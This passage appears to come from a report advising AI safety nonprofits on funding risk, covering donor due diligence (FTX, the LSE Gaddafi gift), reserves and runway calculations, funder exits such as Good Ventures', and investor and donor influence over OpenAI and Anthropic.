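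Professional investors with far more resources also missed the fraud. Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, spent about eight months examining FTX in 2021. It reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit, took advice from outside lawyers and cybersecurity specialists, and gathered opinions on the management team. In *Our Chairman's Statement on FTX Internal Review*, Temasek's chairman later blamed fraud that insiders had intentionally hidden. But concealment is only part of the explanation. A reader's comment beneath *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* quotes a report that FTX had not asked its auditors to examine its internal controls, which the law does not require of private companies.

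A charity working only from documents had little chance of detecting the fraud, but several ordinary checks would have given it reasons to be cautious.

| Check | What it would have shown before November 2022 | Reason for caution? |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Four named donors, all from Bankman-Fried's companies | Yes: one fortune behind the whole fund |
| What the wealth consists of | A young crypto exchange and a trading firm with the same founder | Yes, about volatility, though not about fraud |
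| Accounts | An audited profit | Only if someone asked what the auditors had examined |
| Licenses and regulation | Nothing that put Temasek off | No |
| Ownership | Bankman-Fried was reportedly registered as Alameda's sole owner | Yes: nobody could overrule him |
| Former colleagues | Claims of dishonesty and unreliable books | Yes, the strongest of all |

Calling Bankman-Fried's former colleagues would have been easier for some grantees than for others. Many former Alameda employees belonged to the same movement as the grantees, but one early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in it discouraged people from speaking up. A group with no ties to the movement would not have known whom to call. Its best chance was to ask a larger funder in confidence, and even then it would have heard conflicting accounts.

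A charity that hears conflicting accounts of a donor can still accept a gift. It can take a smaller sum, or take the money and decline to praise the donor. In 2022 Elon Musk texted MacAskill to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" By then he had reportedly heard things that gave him good reason not to vouch for Bankman-Fried, whether or not it was right to accept the grants. The former Alameda employee argues more generally that checks should be done by default, because people who wait for warning signs tend to do nothing until they are almost certain.

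### The Gaddafi gift to the London School of Economics

The London School of Economics (LSE) had a clearer warning in its own files, but its governing council never saw it. In December 2008 David Held, who co-directed a research center there, asked Saif Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan ruler, for a donation. LSE had awarded Saif a doctorate about six weeks earlier. His foundation offered £1.5 million in five equal yearly payments.

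LSE's fundraising committee asked where the foundation would get the money. Saif replied that it would come from BP, Shell and British Gas, and Woolf found that nobody at LSE checked with any of them. BP's chairman, Peter Sutherland, also chaired LSE's council and could have said how unlikely this was, but nobody told him that Saif had named BP. After the council approved the gift, Saif's assistant named three other companies, from Turkey, Italy and Scotland, which were all working in Libya or bidding to work there. Those three were supposed to cover only the first £900,000, and LSE never established who was really paying.

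Staff in the fundraising office had found that one of the three companies had a record of paying bribes to win contracts, and that about 25 million of the foundation's 27 million Libyan dinars in income came from a body that Colonel Gaddafi had set up. Their two memos did not reach the council. For the June 2009 meeting, council members received no papers on the gift, and the agenda did not mention Libya. Held, who had asked for the money, presented the proposal. He joined the foundation's board five days after the council approved it.

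The senior people involved were also considering different questions. The director, Howard Davies, thought the council had to decide whether to engage with Libya at all. Held stressed that the money was private, and the head of fundraising was reassured that it came from a charitable foundation. LSE told its council that the foundation had United Nations accreditation, but this meant little more than a link with the UN's public information department. When the council reconsidered the gift in October, it had press clippings and a dissenting note from Fred Halliday, a professor of international relations, who called the foundation's independence "a legal fiction." The council still confirmed the gift, though Woolf doubted that it would have done so if it had seen all the available information.

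By the time the inquiry began in March 2011, LSE had received £300,000 of the money, and its commercial arm had won a £2.2 million contract to train Libyan civil servants, according to BBC News' *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya*. Davies resigned that month. Times Higher Education's *Woolf returns damning verdict on LSE’s Libya links* reported that LSE accepted all 15 of the inquiry's recommendations. Gulf News' *London School of Economics slammed over Gaddafi ties* said these included a code of ethics, a new policy on outside donations and a body to monitor postgraduate admissions. A simpler rule would probably have stopped this gift. It would require LSE to give its council the research file itself and to contact the supposed source of the money.

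### How often large donors get into trouble

Some donors will pass every check and still end in disgrace. The best available figures on how often this happens are for signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Two researchers searched online for signatories' names with "lawsuit" and "crime", and checked their Wikipedia pages. They stopped after 115 of the 232 signatories because the work was taking too long. Of those 115, 41% had faced at least one allegation of substantial misconduct, 25% had been accused of financial misconduct, 10% had been convicted of it, and 4% had spent at least a day in prison.

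The "convictions" in these percentages include civil judgments, which require less proof than criminal ones, and the researchers set no firm standard for what counted as an allegation. With a sample this small, the true conviction rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. The cases also vary widely in severity, and one of the longest prison sentences was for an illegal yacht license. The figures are not evidence that philanthropists behave worse than other billionaires, because the researchers did not look at any others. They did compare the signatories with startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, 1% to 2% of which had faced serious fraud allegations. But that figure counts companies instead of people, and the companies are much younger.

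For a charity there is a further problem. The figures count everything that has come out so far, including old cases that a web search would reveal before the charity took any money. What it needs to know is the chance of new trouble while the donor is supporting it. Suppose that misconduct comes to light at a steady rate over 30 years in business, and that donors get into trouble independently of one another. If p is the share of signatories with a given kind of trouble, the chance that at least one of n donors runs into it within ten years is

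1 − (1 − p)^(n × 10/30)

| Kind of trouble | Share of signatories | Chance with 5 donors | Chance with 10 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in prison | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Conviction or civil judgment for financial misconduct | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| Accusation of financial misconduct | 25% | 38% | 62% |
| Any allegation of substantial misconduct | 41% | 58% | 83% |

An organization with five billionaire donors thus has roughly a one in six chance that one of them will lose a financial case within ten years. The 30-year period is a guess, and a shorter one would raise the figures. Donors who made their money together are also likely to be caught up in the same scandal, as at FTX, which makes a scandal less likely in any given decade but more damaging if it happens.

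The table also shows a drawback of spreading income across more donors. Going from five equal donors to ten nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them is convicted. Each donor then provides half as much income, so the expected financial loss stays the same, but the organization has to explain itself to the press more often.

### What British regulators ask of a small charity

Most gifts need very little checking. The Charity Commission does not expect charities to identify people who put coins in a collecting box. For significant donors, its one-page summary, *Due diligence* (2011), advises charities to know who the donor is, what the donor does and what the donor wants from the charity, and to watch for anything odd. Trustees, the members of a British charity's board, should report unverified or suspicious donations that total £25,000 or more. If they suspect that the money came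 from crime, they should set it apart and go to the police, without returning it or contacting the donor.

The Charity Commission's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) says trustees should start from a position of accepting donations. In hard cases, they should weigh the risks of accepting against the risks of refusing, consider the charity's purposes, and see whether better terms or a public explanation would reduce the harm. They should not let their personal views of the donor lead them to act against the charity's interests. The Commission will generally get involved only if trustees cannot show that they used sound judgment and a considered process.

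Furness's *New guidance on when trustees should accept, refuse, or return* explains that trustees must refuse a donation if its source or conditions are illegal, or if the donor lacked the mental capacity to give it. Under the fundraising code, as set out in the Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions*, the board must also carry out proportionate checks before it accepts a donation. It may refuse one only in exceptional circumstances and must document any refusal.

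A group that evaluates AI companies has a good reason to refuse their money if taking it would make the group's findings lose their value, provided the board records the reason. Although there is a presumption in favor of accepting donations, the Charity Commission also tells trustees to consider carefully any donation that might compromise their charity's independence.

Checking beforehand matters all the more because a charity can usually return a gift only if it has a legal obligation or some other special ground to do so. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that an accepted gift is a charitable asset, which the charity can generally use only for its purposes.

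For a charity with three employees and one new donor offering £100,000, these checks might take a day or two. The charity would search the registers and sanctions lists, discuss the source of the money, spend an hour or two reading about the donor, hold a board discussion and put a note on file. The same checks might not have exposed the fraud at FTX. In 2022, a British grantee could have completed them all, found a profitable company with audited accounts, and accepted FTX's money in full compliance with the rules.

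## Planning for the loss of a major funder

A funder that passes every check can still stop giving. The board therefore needs to know its runway, the number of months the organization can operate on its reserves and remaining income:

runway in months = 12 × reserves ÷ (yearly spending − remaining yearly income)

Only money the organization is free to spend on salaries counts as reserves, so a restricted gift does not count. A building counts only if a bank will lend against it. Lightcone Infrastructure owns a building worth about $1 million next to its Berkeley campus, but commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits and offered it poor rates.

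### A worked case

Suppose a research group spends $5 million a year and has $2 million in reserves. Funder A gives it $3.5 million (70%), funder B gives $1 million, and smaller donors give $500,000. Whatever hurts A probably hurts B too.

| Event | Remaining income | Monthly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves | $1.5 million | $292,000 | 6.9 months |
| A leaves and B halves its grant | $1.0 million | $333,000 | 6 months |
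| The same, and A's bankruptcy estate reclaims money | $1.0 million | $333,000 | None |

The last row assumes that the estate demands back a year's grants, $3.5 million, and that the group returns half and spends another 15% on lawyers. Those were roughly the proportions when Lightcone settled with the FTX estate. The total cost is $2.3 million, more than the group's entire reserves. In practice the claim would probably arrive months or years later, when the group had even less in the bank.

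B's cut matters much less. If B halved its grant while A stayed, the reserves would last four years. The group could not survive the repayment claim, but that claim arises only if A goes bankrupt. A board can give this risk little weight if its main funder is an old foundation with a mixed portfolio, but not if it depends on the founder of a young company. After losing A and half of B's grant, the group would need $1 million to pay its staff through a three-month closure. That leaves at most $1 million for repayment and legal fees, enough to settle a claim on about $1.5 million of grants if those costs were in the same proportion to the grants as Lightcone's.

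How quickly the board acts matters almost as much as the size of the reserves. If the board cuts spending by 30% on the day A leaves, the money lasts 12 months, ignoring severance pay. If it waits three months in the hope of finding a new funder, the money lasts just under ten months in total, and if it waits six months, the money lasts seven and a half. Deciding which projects to cut first is easier before anyone's job is at stake.

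Seven months is also about as long as a replacement grant can take. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform with a funding round every three months. Recommendations come about two months after the deadline, and funders have another two months to pay. A group that met the August 2026 deadline could expect any money it was awarded by late December, but one that applied a day late might wait until late March, seven months after applying. To cover such gaps, funders can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round supports the same project, money from that round repays the budget.

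### How Good Ventures left several areas in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas and, by default, enter no new ones in the near term. Those areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had planned to give $700 million in 2023, and 5% of that would be $35 million. That is a small change for the funder, but more than ten times what Lightcone was spending in a year.

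Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas Good Ventures would stop funding. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) gave one example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to take up. Readers inferred others, including the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Lightcone learned that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it because it did "rationality community building". The rationality community, which is centered on Lightcone's site LessWrong, tries to improve human reasoning and has worried about AI for longer than most.

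Good Ventures said it made the decision because its leaders had limited time. Each new area took energy to understand, and Good Ventures had expanded too fast to keep up. It said the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work and apologized to them.

Moskovitz explained his reasons more fully in the comments on Berger's post. Reputation was one of them, but he objected when readers treated the decision as only a matter of public relations. He said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were scarcer than money. He also disliked the rationalists' habit of judging ideas separately from the people who hold them, which he thought made room for people he did not want to support. He wrote that he could not control a community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it."

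One reader suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker and leave the controversial choices to it. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group that later supported San Francisco's district attorney. Many residents blamed the couple for his record, although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for him.

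Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, made the most pointed criticism. He had spent years on projects meant to bring in other funders, and said that Open Philanthropy had declined to support them and discouraged the work. He argued that Open Philanthropy was therefore partly responsible for the dependence that Berger now called a structural risk. Moskovitz accepted much of the blame for the lost time, and said that FTX's arrival had made it feel as if more funders were coming.

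Other readers objected to how Good Ventures left. One argued that grantees need longer notice when a funder abandons a whole area, as workers do in a mass layoff, because they all look for money at once. Another asked how new donors could fill the gaps when nobody had said what they were. When someone made a similar complaint, Moskovitz replied that every detail gave critics something more to attack. Habryka also reported a chilling effect among Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Moskovitz said he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it.

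The criticism of the process is more convincing than the criticism of the decision. A donor who has to answer for grants is entitled to choose them, and the total for farm animal welfare, for example, did not fall. But Good Ventures said it wanted other donors to step in, and the secrecy made that harder.

In October 2025, more than 15 months after the original announcement, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was now willing to fund work on digital minds and to consider some right-of-center AI policy work. A group with seven months of runway could not have waited that long.

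### Lightcone's two fundraisers

Lightcone had already shrunk from about $8 million a year to $3 million after FTX collapsed. Large gifts helped it through 2023, including $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their money in cryptocurrency. When Good Ventures also left, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was the only large institutional funder remaining. The fund was withholding half of what it awarded to recover money it had advanced for the FTX settlement. Habryka roughly estimated that Lightcone could count on a sixth of its 2022 funding.

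It turned to its readers at the end of 2024 and again a year later.

| | 2024 fundraiser | 2025 fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | About $200,000 | Less than a month's spending |
| Needed for the next year | $3 million | $2 million |
| Raised | Just over $2 million | At least $1.46 million |

The first drive fell almost $1 million short. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another fund closed the gap in mid-2025, and total donations for the year were about $3.1 million. For the second drive, Lightcone said it would close and start selling its campus if it raised less than $1.4 million. In June 2026, its page on the donation site every.org showed $1,457,155, not counting any gifts made by other routes.

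So Lightcone survived, but it never built a reserve. It also had advantages that few research groups share. LessWrong has millions of visitors a year, and several donors said they owed their careers to it. Even so, individual donors were unpredictable. One who had given $100,000 in the first drive gave nothing in the second because of doubts about Lightcone's newer projects. One couple doubled their gift to $100,000, mainly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies.

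Habryka's main argument was that Lightcone's former funders still thought it cost-effective and had left for other reasons. This is only partly confirmed. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, thought LessWrong had done a lot of good. But Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, and Rose was not sure what it would have decided.

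A public appeal by MIRI, another organization with a large following, also fell well short of its goal, which was $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. More than 70% of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December, so MIRI could not have known the outcome until the last week of the year. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and three-fifths of the new money came from Moskovitz alone.

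Two well-known organizations raised between $1 million and $4 million per fundraising drive from the public and matching funds. That much could save a small group, but the group in the worked example would need to raise $3.5 million every year.

Moskovitz has since tentatively put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The money goes to other organizations, but Lightcone charges the funders a 3% platform fee, or about $600,000 on a $20 million round.

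### Gifts in volatile assets

Many AI safety donors hold their wealth in cryptocurrency or shares, and often give it in that form. In 2021 Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Shiba Inu tokens nominally worth more than $600 million. Nominal value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which comes from much smaller trades. Selling a large block quickly drives the price down, so the recipient has to sell in stages and cannot know beforehand how much it will get.

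Bitcoin is much easier to sell, but a charity that keeps it is still speculating. In August 2025 the founders of the crypto exchange Gemini gave their political fundraising group 188 bitcoin, worth $21.5 million at about $114,000 each. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bitcoin Slump Cuts Millions From Winklevoss Super-PAC Donation* (2026), the group still held all of it on 31 December. Each $10,000 fall in the price cost the group $1.9 million. But a charity that had kept its bitcoin from November 2022, when one cost about $16,000, until August 2025 would have had seven times as much money.

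For an operating reserve, though, a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good. If the research group in the worked case kept its $2 million in bitcoin and the price halved, its runway after losing A would fall from 6.9 months to 3.4, probably too short to find another funder. If the price doubled, the group would have almost 14 months, but it might not need the last few.

The donor's next gift may also shrink if the asset loses value. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025 and that this may have reduced giving from donors who had supported it in boom years. If a charity keeps crypto donors' gifts in crypto, a fall in prices can reduce its reserves and its income at the same time.

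The argument for waiting also comes up with AI investments. A commenter on Lightcone's 2025 appeal expected two investment funds to return more than 25% a year and asked whether people with money in them should give later. Habryka answered that Lightcone's fundraising would be easier anyway if those funds did well, and that people often don't give more when their assets rise. But Habryka also expected Lightcone to invest some of its own money in a similar way.

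A reasonable rule is to sell enough donated assets at once to cover the organization's needs for the next year or two, and to hold only what it could lose without cutting staff. Some gifts can't be sold right away. Lightcone received private company shares in its 2024 fundraising drive and a year later was still expecting to sell them. An organization should not count such shares toward its runway until it has sold them.

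A funder's yearly total can vary too, even if it pays in cash. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $35 million in 2025 and announced a range of $20 million to $40 million for 2026. A grantee budgeting from that announcement had to allow for anything from a fall of more than 40% in the fund's total giving to a rise of about 14%.

### Terms that soften a loss

An organization can ask for better terms while the funder still wants to support it. Each of these terms has a drawback for the funder or the organization.

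**Payment in advance** gives the most protection against a funder changing its mind. MIRI has Moskovitz's $10 million whatever he thinks of its work next year. The funder gives up investment returns and the ability to stop if the work goes badly, so it will usually pay in advance only to organizations it knows well. Advance payment gives less protection against the funder's bankruptcy, because the bankruptcy estate can sometimes reclaim the money.

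A multi-year commitment lets an organization hire people for longer than one grant cycle, but the funder may become unable to pay, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees found. Conditions can make the commitment even less secure. According to *Lightcone Commons*, Tallinn's tentative $10 million for the first round depended on $10 million from other funders. They had offered about $14.3 million, including $5 million from Moskovitz. If he had withdrawn, their total would have fallen to about $9.3 million and Tallinn's condition would have failed, so one departure could have removed $15 million of the $24.3 million. Matching offers attract donors, but an organization should count on the money only once it has met the condition.

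**A notice period** of six months from A would give the group in the worked case another $1.75 million and let it last almost 13 months from the announcement. But the funder would have to keep paying for work it no longer wants, which may make it more hesitant to start funding a group at all.

**A final grant on exit** can provide the same $1.75 million at once. This is safer for the organization if the funder's finances are shaky, and it lets a funder that worries about its reputation end the relationship cleanly. But it tempts the organization to put off cuts, so the board should decide when it receives the grant how much smaller the budget will be when the money runs out.

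**A cap on one funder's share** limits the damage if that funder withdraws. Habryka, who intensely regrets having relied so much on Open Philanthropy, does not want employees of the leading AI companies to provide more than 40% to 50% of Lightcone's funding. The limit exempts Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom Habryka considers more independent. A commenter objected that 20 employees with different opinions were much less likely to all withdraw than a single foundation. Habryka agreed that the employees would be safer, but expected people in the same social circle to think alike and exert quiet pressure.

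Capping one funder's share of income is expensive for an organization with few other donors. If the group in the worked case limited A to 40% of its income and kept its other $1.5 million, it could accept only $1 million from A and would have to halve its budget. If A agrees, the group would do better to cap A's share of its yearly spending and put the rest of A's money into reserves. Some funders look for groups in this position. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, for example, considers whether each project would benefit from diverse funding.

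**Earned income** depends on customers instead of donors. Lightcone rents out its campus, Lighthaven, for conferences and training programs. Lighthaven's revenue rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.2 million in 2025, but it cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest that Lightcone owes even in a bad year. One customer, the research training program MATS, brought in about $1.2 million of the revenue and then decided to move its 2026 summer program elsewhere. Most other customers pay more per day, so Habryka thinks the move will raise revenue in the long run. He still expects revenue to grow by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, but that is less than seemed likely before MATS decided to leave. An organization can depend too much on one customer, just as it can on one donor, but MATS seems easier to replace than most large donors.

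Other projects have almost nothing to sell. Lightcone estimated that advertisements on LessWrong would bring in around $40,000 a year, while running the site costs more than $1 million.

### The cost of idle reserves

Reserves protect against every kind of loss, and once the money is in the bank, using it requires no funder's agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, aims to hold 12 months of reserves. For the group in the worked case, 12 months of full spending would be $5 million. To last 12 months after losing A, it would need $3.5 million in reserves, which is $1.5 million more than it has.

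People who expect transformative AI within a few years have a serious objection to saving that much. If the most important decisions about AI will come in the next two years, money still unspent in year five will have done no good, whereas the $1.5 million could pay for almost four months of the group's work today. Donors may also prefer to give to groups that will spend the money now.

A rough calculation shows when saving is still worthwhile. Let R be the extra reserve, q the chance that the main funder leaves while the work still matters, s the amount by which the reserve raises the group's chance of surviving that loss, and W the value of the work it would do afterwards. If the group never gets to use a reserve it turns out not to need, saving is better when

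q × s × W > (1 − q) × R

Suppose A has a 25% chance of leaving, and the extra $1.5 million raises the group's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. The right side is then $1.125 million, so W must exceed $11.25 million, or a little over two years of work at the current budget. The group should save the money if it expects its work to matter for five more years, but spend it if it expects only one.

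Some of the assumptions favor spending and others favor saving. An unneeded reserve is rarely a complete waste, since the group can spend it as the critical period approaches. But W is too high if the funders who rescue this group would otherwise have supported an equally good one. The 25% and the 40 points are guesses, and a board should use its own estimates.

The calculation also leaves out the time that leaders spend fundraising when reserves are low. Before the two large gifts arrived, MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 on fundraising. Lightcone's leaders wrote a fundraising appeal of almost 15,000 words. Although they think powerful AI is coming soon, they still listed more runway among the things they most wanted in 2025.

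Organizations with different funders could hold less idle money by sharing a reserve, because they are unlikely to all need it in the same year. If they all depend on Coefficient Giving, or on donors who hold shares in AI companies, they may all need it at once.

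## Limiting what donors and investors can demand

An organization with enough reserves to survive a funder's departure can also refuse that funder's demands. Refusing is harder if the organization gave the funder formal rights when it took the money, or relies on the funder for something besides money.

### How funders get a say

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. A board seat gives a funder a vote on decisions such as the budget and who runs the organization. Some funders ask to send an observer instead, who attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. An observer still learns of plans early, and directors may hesitate to criticize a funder in front of its representative. An organization can keep funders' seats in a minority, end them when the funding ends, and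 ask the representative to leave the room when the board discusses the funder.

Investors often also get vetoes over decisions such as issuing shares or selling the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes an example. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred investors. Anthropic had dropped this rule by autumn 2026, but some new share issues still triggered protections for existing investors if that director objected. A veto can have an effect even if no one uses it, because managers stop proposing what they expect the investor to block. Charities sometimes give funders a veto by accident, by signing a grant agreement that requires the funder's consent to any change in the research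 plan.

A funder can also release money in stages. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $33 billion, part of it only when Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by Augment, a platform for trading private shares. Some milestones, such as signing a lease, are harmless. A deadline for releasing a product is more dangerous because the company may need to delay the release for safety reasons.

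Companies that train large AI models depend on the few firms that can supply enough computing power. If a supplier is also an investor, it may provide part of its investment as credit for its own data centers, which the company cannot spend elsewhere. Using two suppliers reduces this dependence, provided the company's software runs on both suppliers' chips.

A funder with none of these rights can still threaten to leave, and a donor who has already left can sue. The best protection against a lawsuit is a written gift agreement that defines the purpose of the gift, covers what happens if the organization changes its legal form, and replaces all earlier emails and conversations. OpenAI's founders had no such agreement with their largest donor.

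### Musk's money and the first fight over OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others. According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk had pressed the founders to announce that sum instead of $100 million and offered to cover whatever other donors did not give. He gave about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI says other donors gave more than $90 million, so the nonprofit received roughly 13% of the announced amount.

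In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company with Musk. By OpenAI's account, he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. He withheld his funding during the talks, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries. Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and left in early 2018 when the others refused. Musk, however, says he ended his support in response to deceptive conduct, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

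Musk had leverage because he was OpenAI's largest donor and it had little money in reserve. He failed to get control because Hoffman could pay the bills for a while and the other founders were willing to lose Musk's money. But OpenAI still needed billions. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft got no board seat, but it became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing, so OpenAI now depended on Microsoft instead of Musk.

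### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the right to do this without consulting any investor. Microsoft, which had already committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and offered jobs to any staff who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company had the people, the computers and the rights to carry on without OpenAI, and described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them." Microsoft had not yet delivered most of its latest investment,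 much of which was to come as cloud computing.

Employees had money at stake too. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times what OpenAI had been valued at earlier in the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive had no power over the board, but every employee who hoped to sell shares had a reason to want Altman back. He returned within five days, and the sale went ahead. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

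Investors were only part of the reason the board lost. The directors told staff very little about why they had acted, many employees were loyal to Altman, and one of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed the employees' letter. An outside law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors also won some concessions, including that review and a new board that did not at first include Altman. Still, an investor with no vote had made it possible for almost all the staff to leave at once and keep working on the same technology.

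Before dismissing anyone, a board in this position needs to know whether its computing supplier could stop service and who would pay the staff. It should also avoid dismissing anyone just before a share sale if it can wait. Microsoft's control of the computers mattered far more than the observer's seat it received after the crisis and gave up in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

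### SoftBank's condition and the 2025 restructuring

The next large investors put their demands in writing. Those who invested $6.6 billion in OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a $40 billion round that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk was more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

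OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and headquartered. SoftBank went ahead anyway, so it apparently cared more about getting ordinary shares without a cap on returns than about removing the nonprofit. Musk had made the restructuring harder in February by offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer, but the attorneys general could still compare any lower valuation with it.

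OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which reorganized its ownership, on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The recapitalization removed the caps on investors' returns and ended the nonprofit's claim to everything above those caps.

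OpenAI's foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also secured a safety committee, under the foundation, that can stop a model's release, and a rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. These protections are stronger than those in the original plan. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so if the foundation overruled the company, its directors would mostly be reversing their own decisions.

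SoftBank got what it wanted because OpenAI needed SoftBank's money by a certain date and had already planned to spend it. The attorneys general had power because they could have gone to court to block the transaction. Their intervention is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of an outsider with no money at stake changing the terms of a deal.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, when he already owned a competing company, xAI. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, the theory that people who control a gift made for a particular charitable purpose may not later turn it to private gain. Musk argued that he had given his $44 million to develop AI for the public and that Altman and Brockman had used it to build a business. His second claim, unjust enrichment, was that they had profited unfairly and should give up the gains. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

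An attorney general normally enforces a charity's purposes, but California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control, according to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring. She thought the evidence on whether a trust existed could go either way.

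Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust, and for an order to unwind the for-profit company, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) put the damages sought from OpenAI and Microsoft at up to $180 billion. Even the lower sum is about 3,400 times what he had given. He also sought Altman's removal from the board. A donor who had left eight years earlier could therefore threaten the whole structure of a company that was valued at $852 billion and preparing to list its shares.

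The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after 11 days of testimony and argument, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot." The claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

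He has a point, because neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The case therefore gives other charities no guidance on how far their early emails with a donor can limit what they do later, and a donor who sues promptly might get a different result.

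Musk had argued that the time limit for suing should start only when he discovered the alleged misconduct, and no juror agreed. A charity that plans to change its structure should therefore tell its early donors openly and in writing. Telling them may provoke a lawsuit sooner, but it makes one much less likely years later, when undoing the change would cost far more.

### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

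Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, designed a different defense against investors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no say in day-to-day management.

The trust's appointees did not hold a majority on the board for much of 2026. As loops explains, the trust chose four of the seven directors, the common stockholders two and the preferred investors one. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four, resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled the seat in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. To overrule him, the trust's directors would have needed a vote from the other side.

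Stockholders could also change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, sets out three ways to change it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on a change with the directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees, which the designers described as a kind of failsafe. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not judge how easy this would be. Some worried that Amazon and Google might reach the threshold together.

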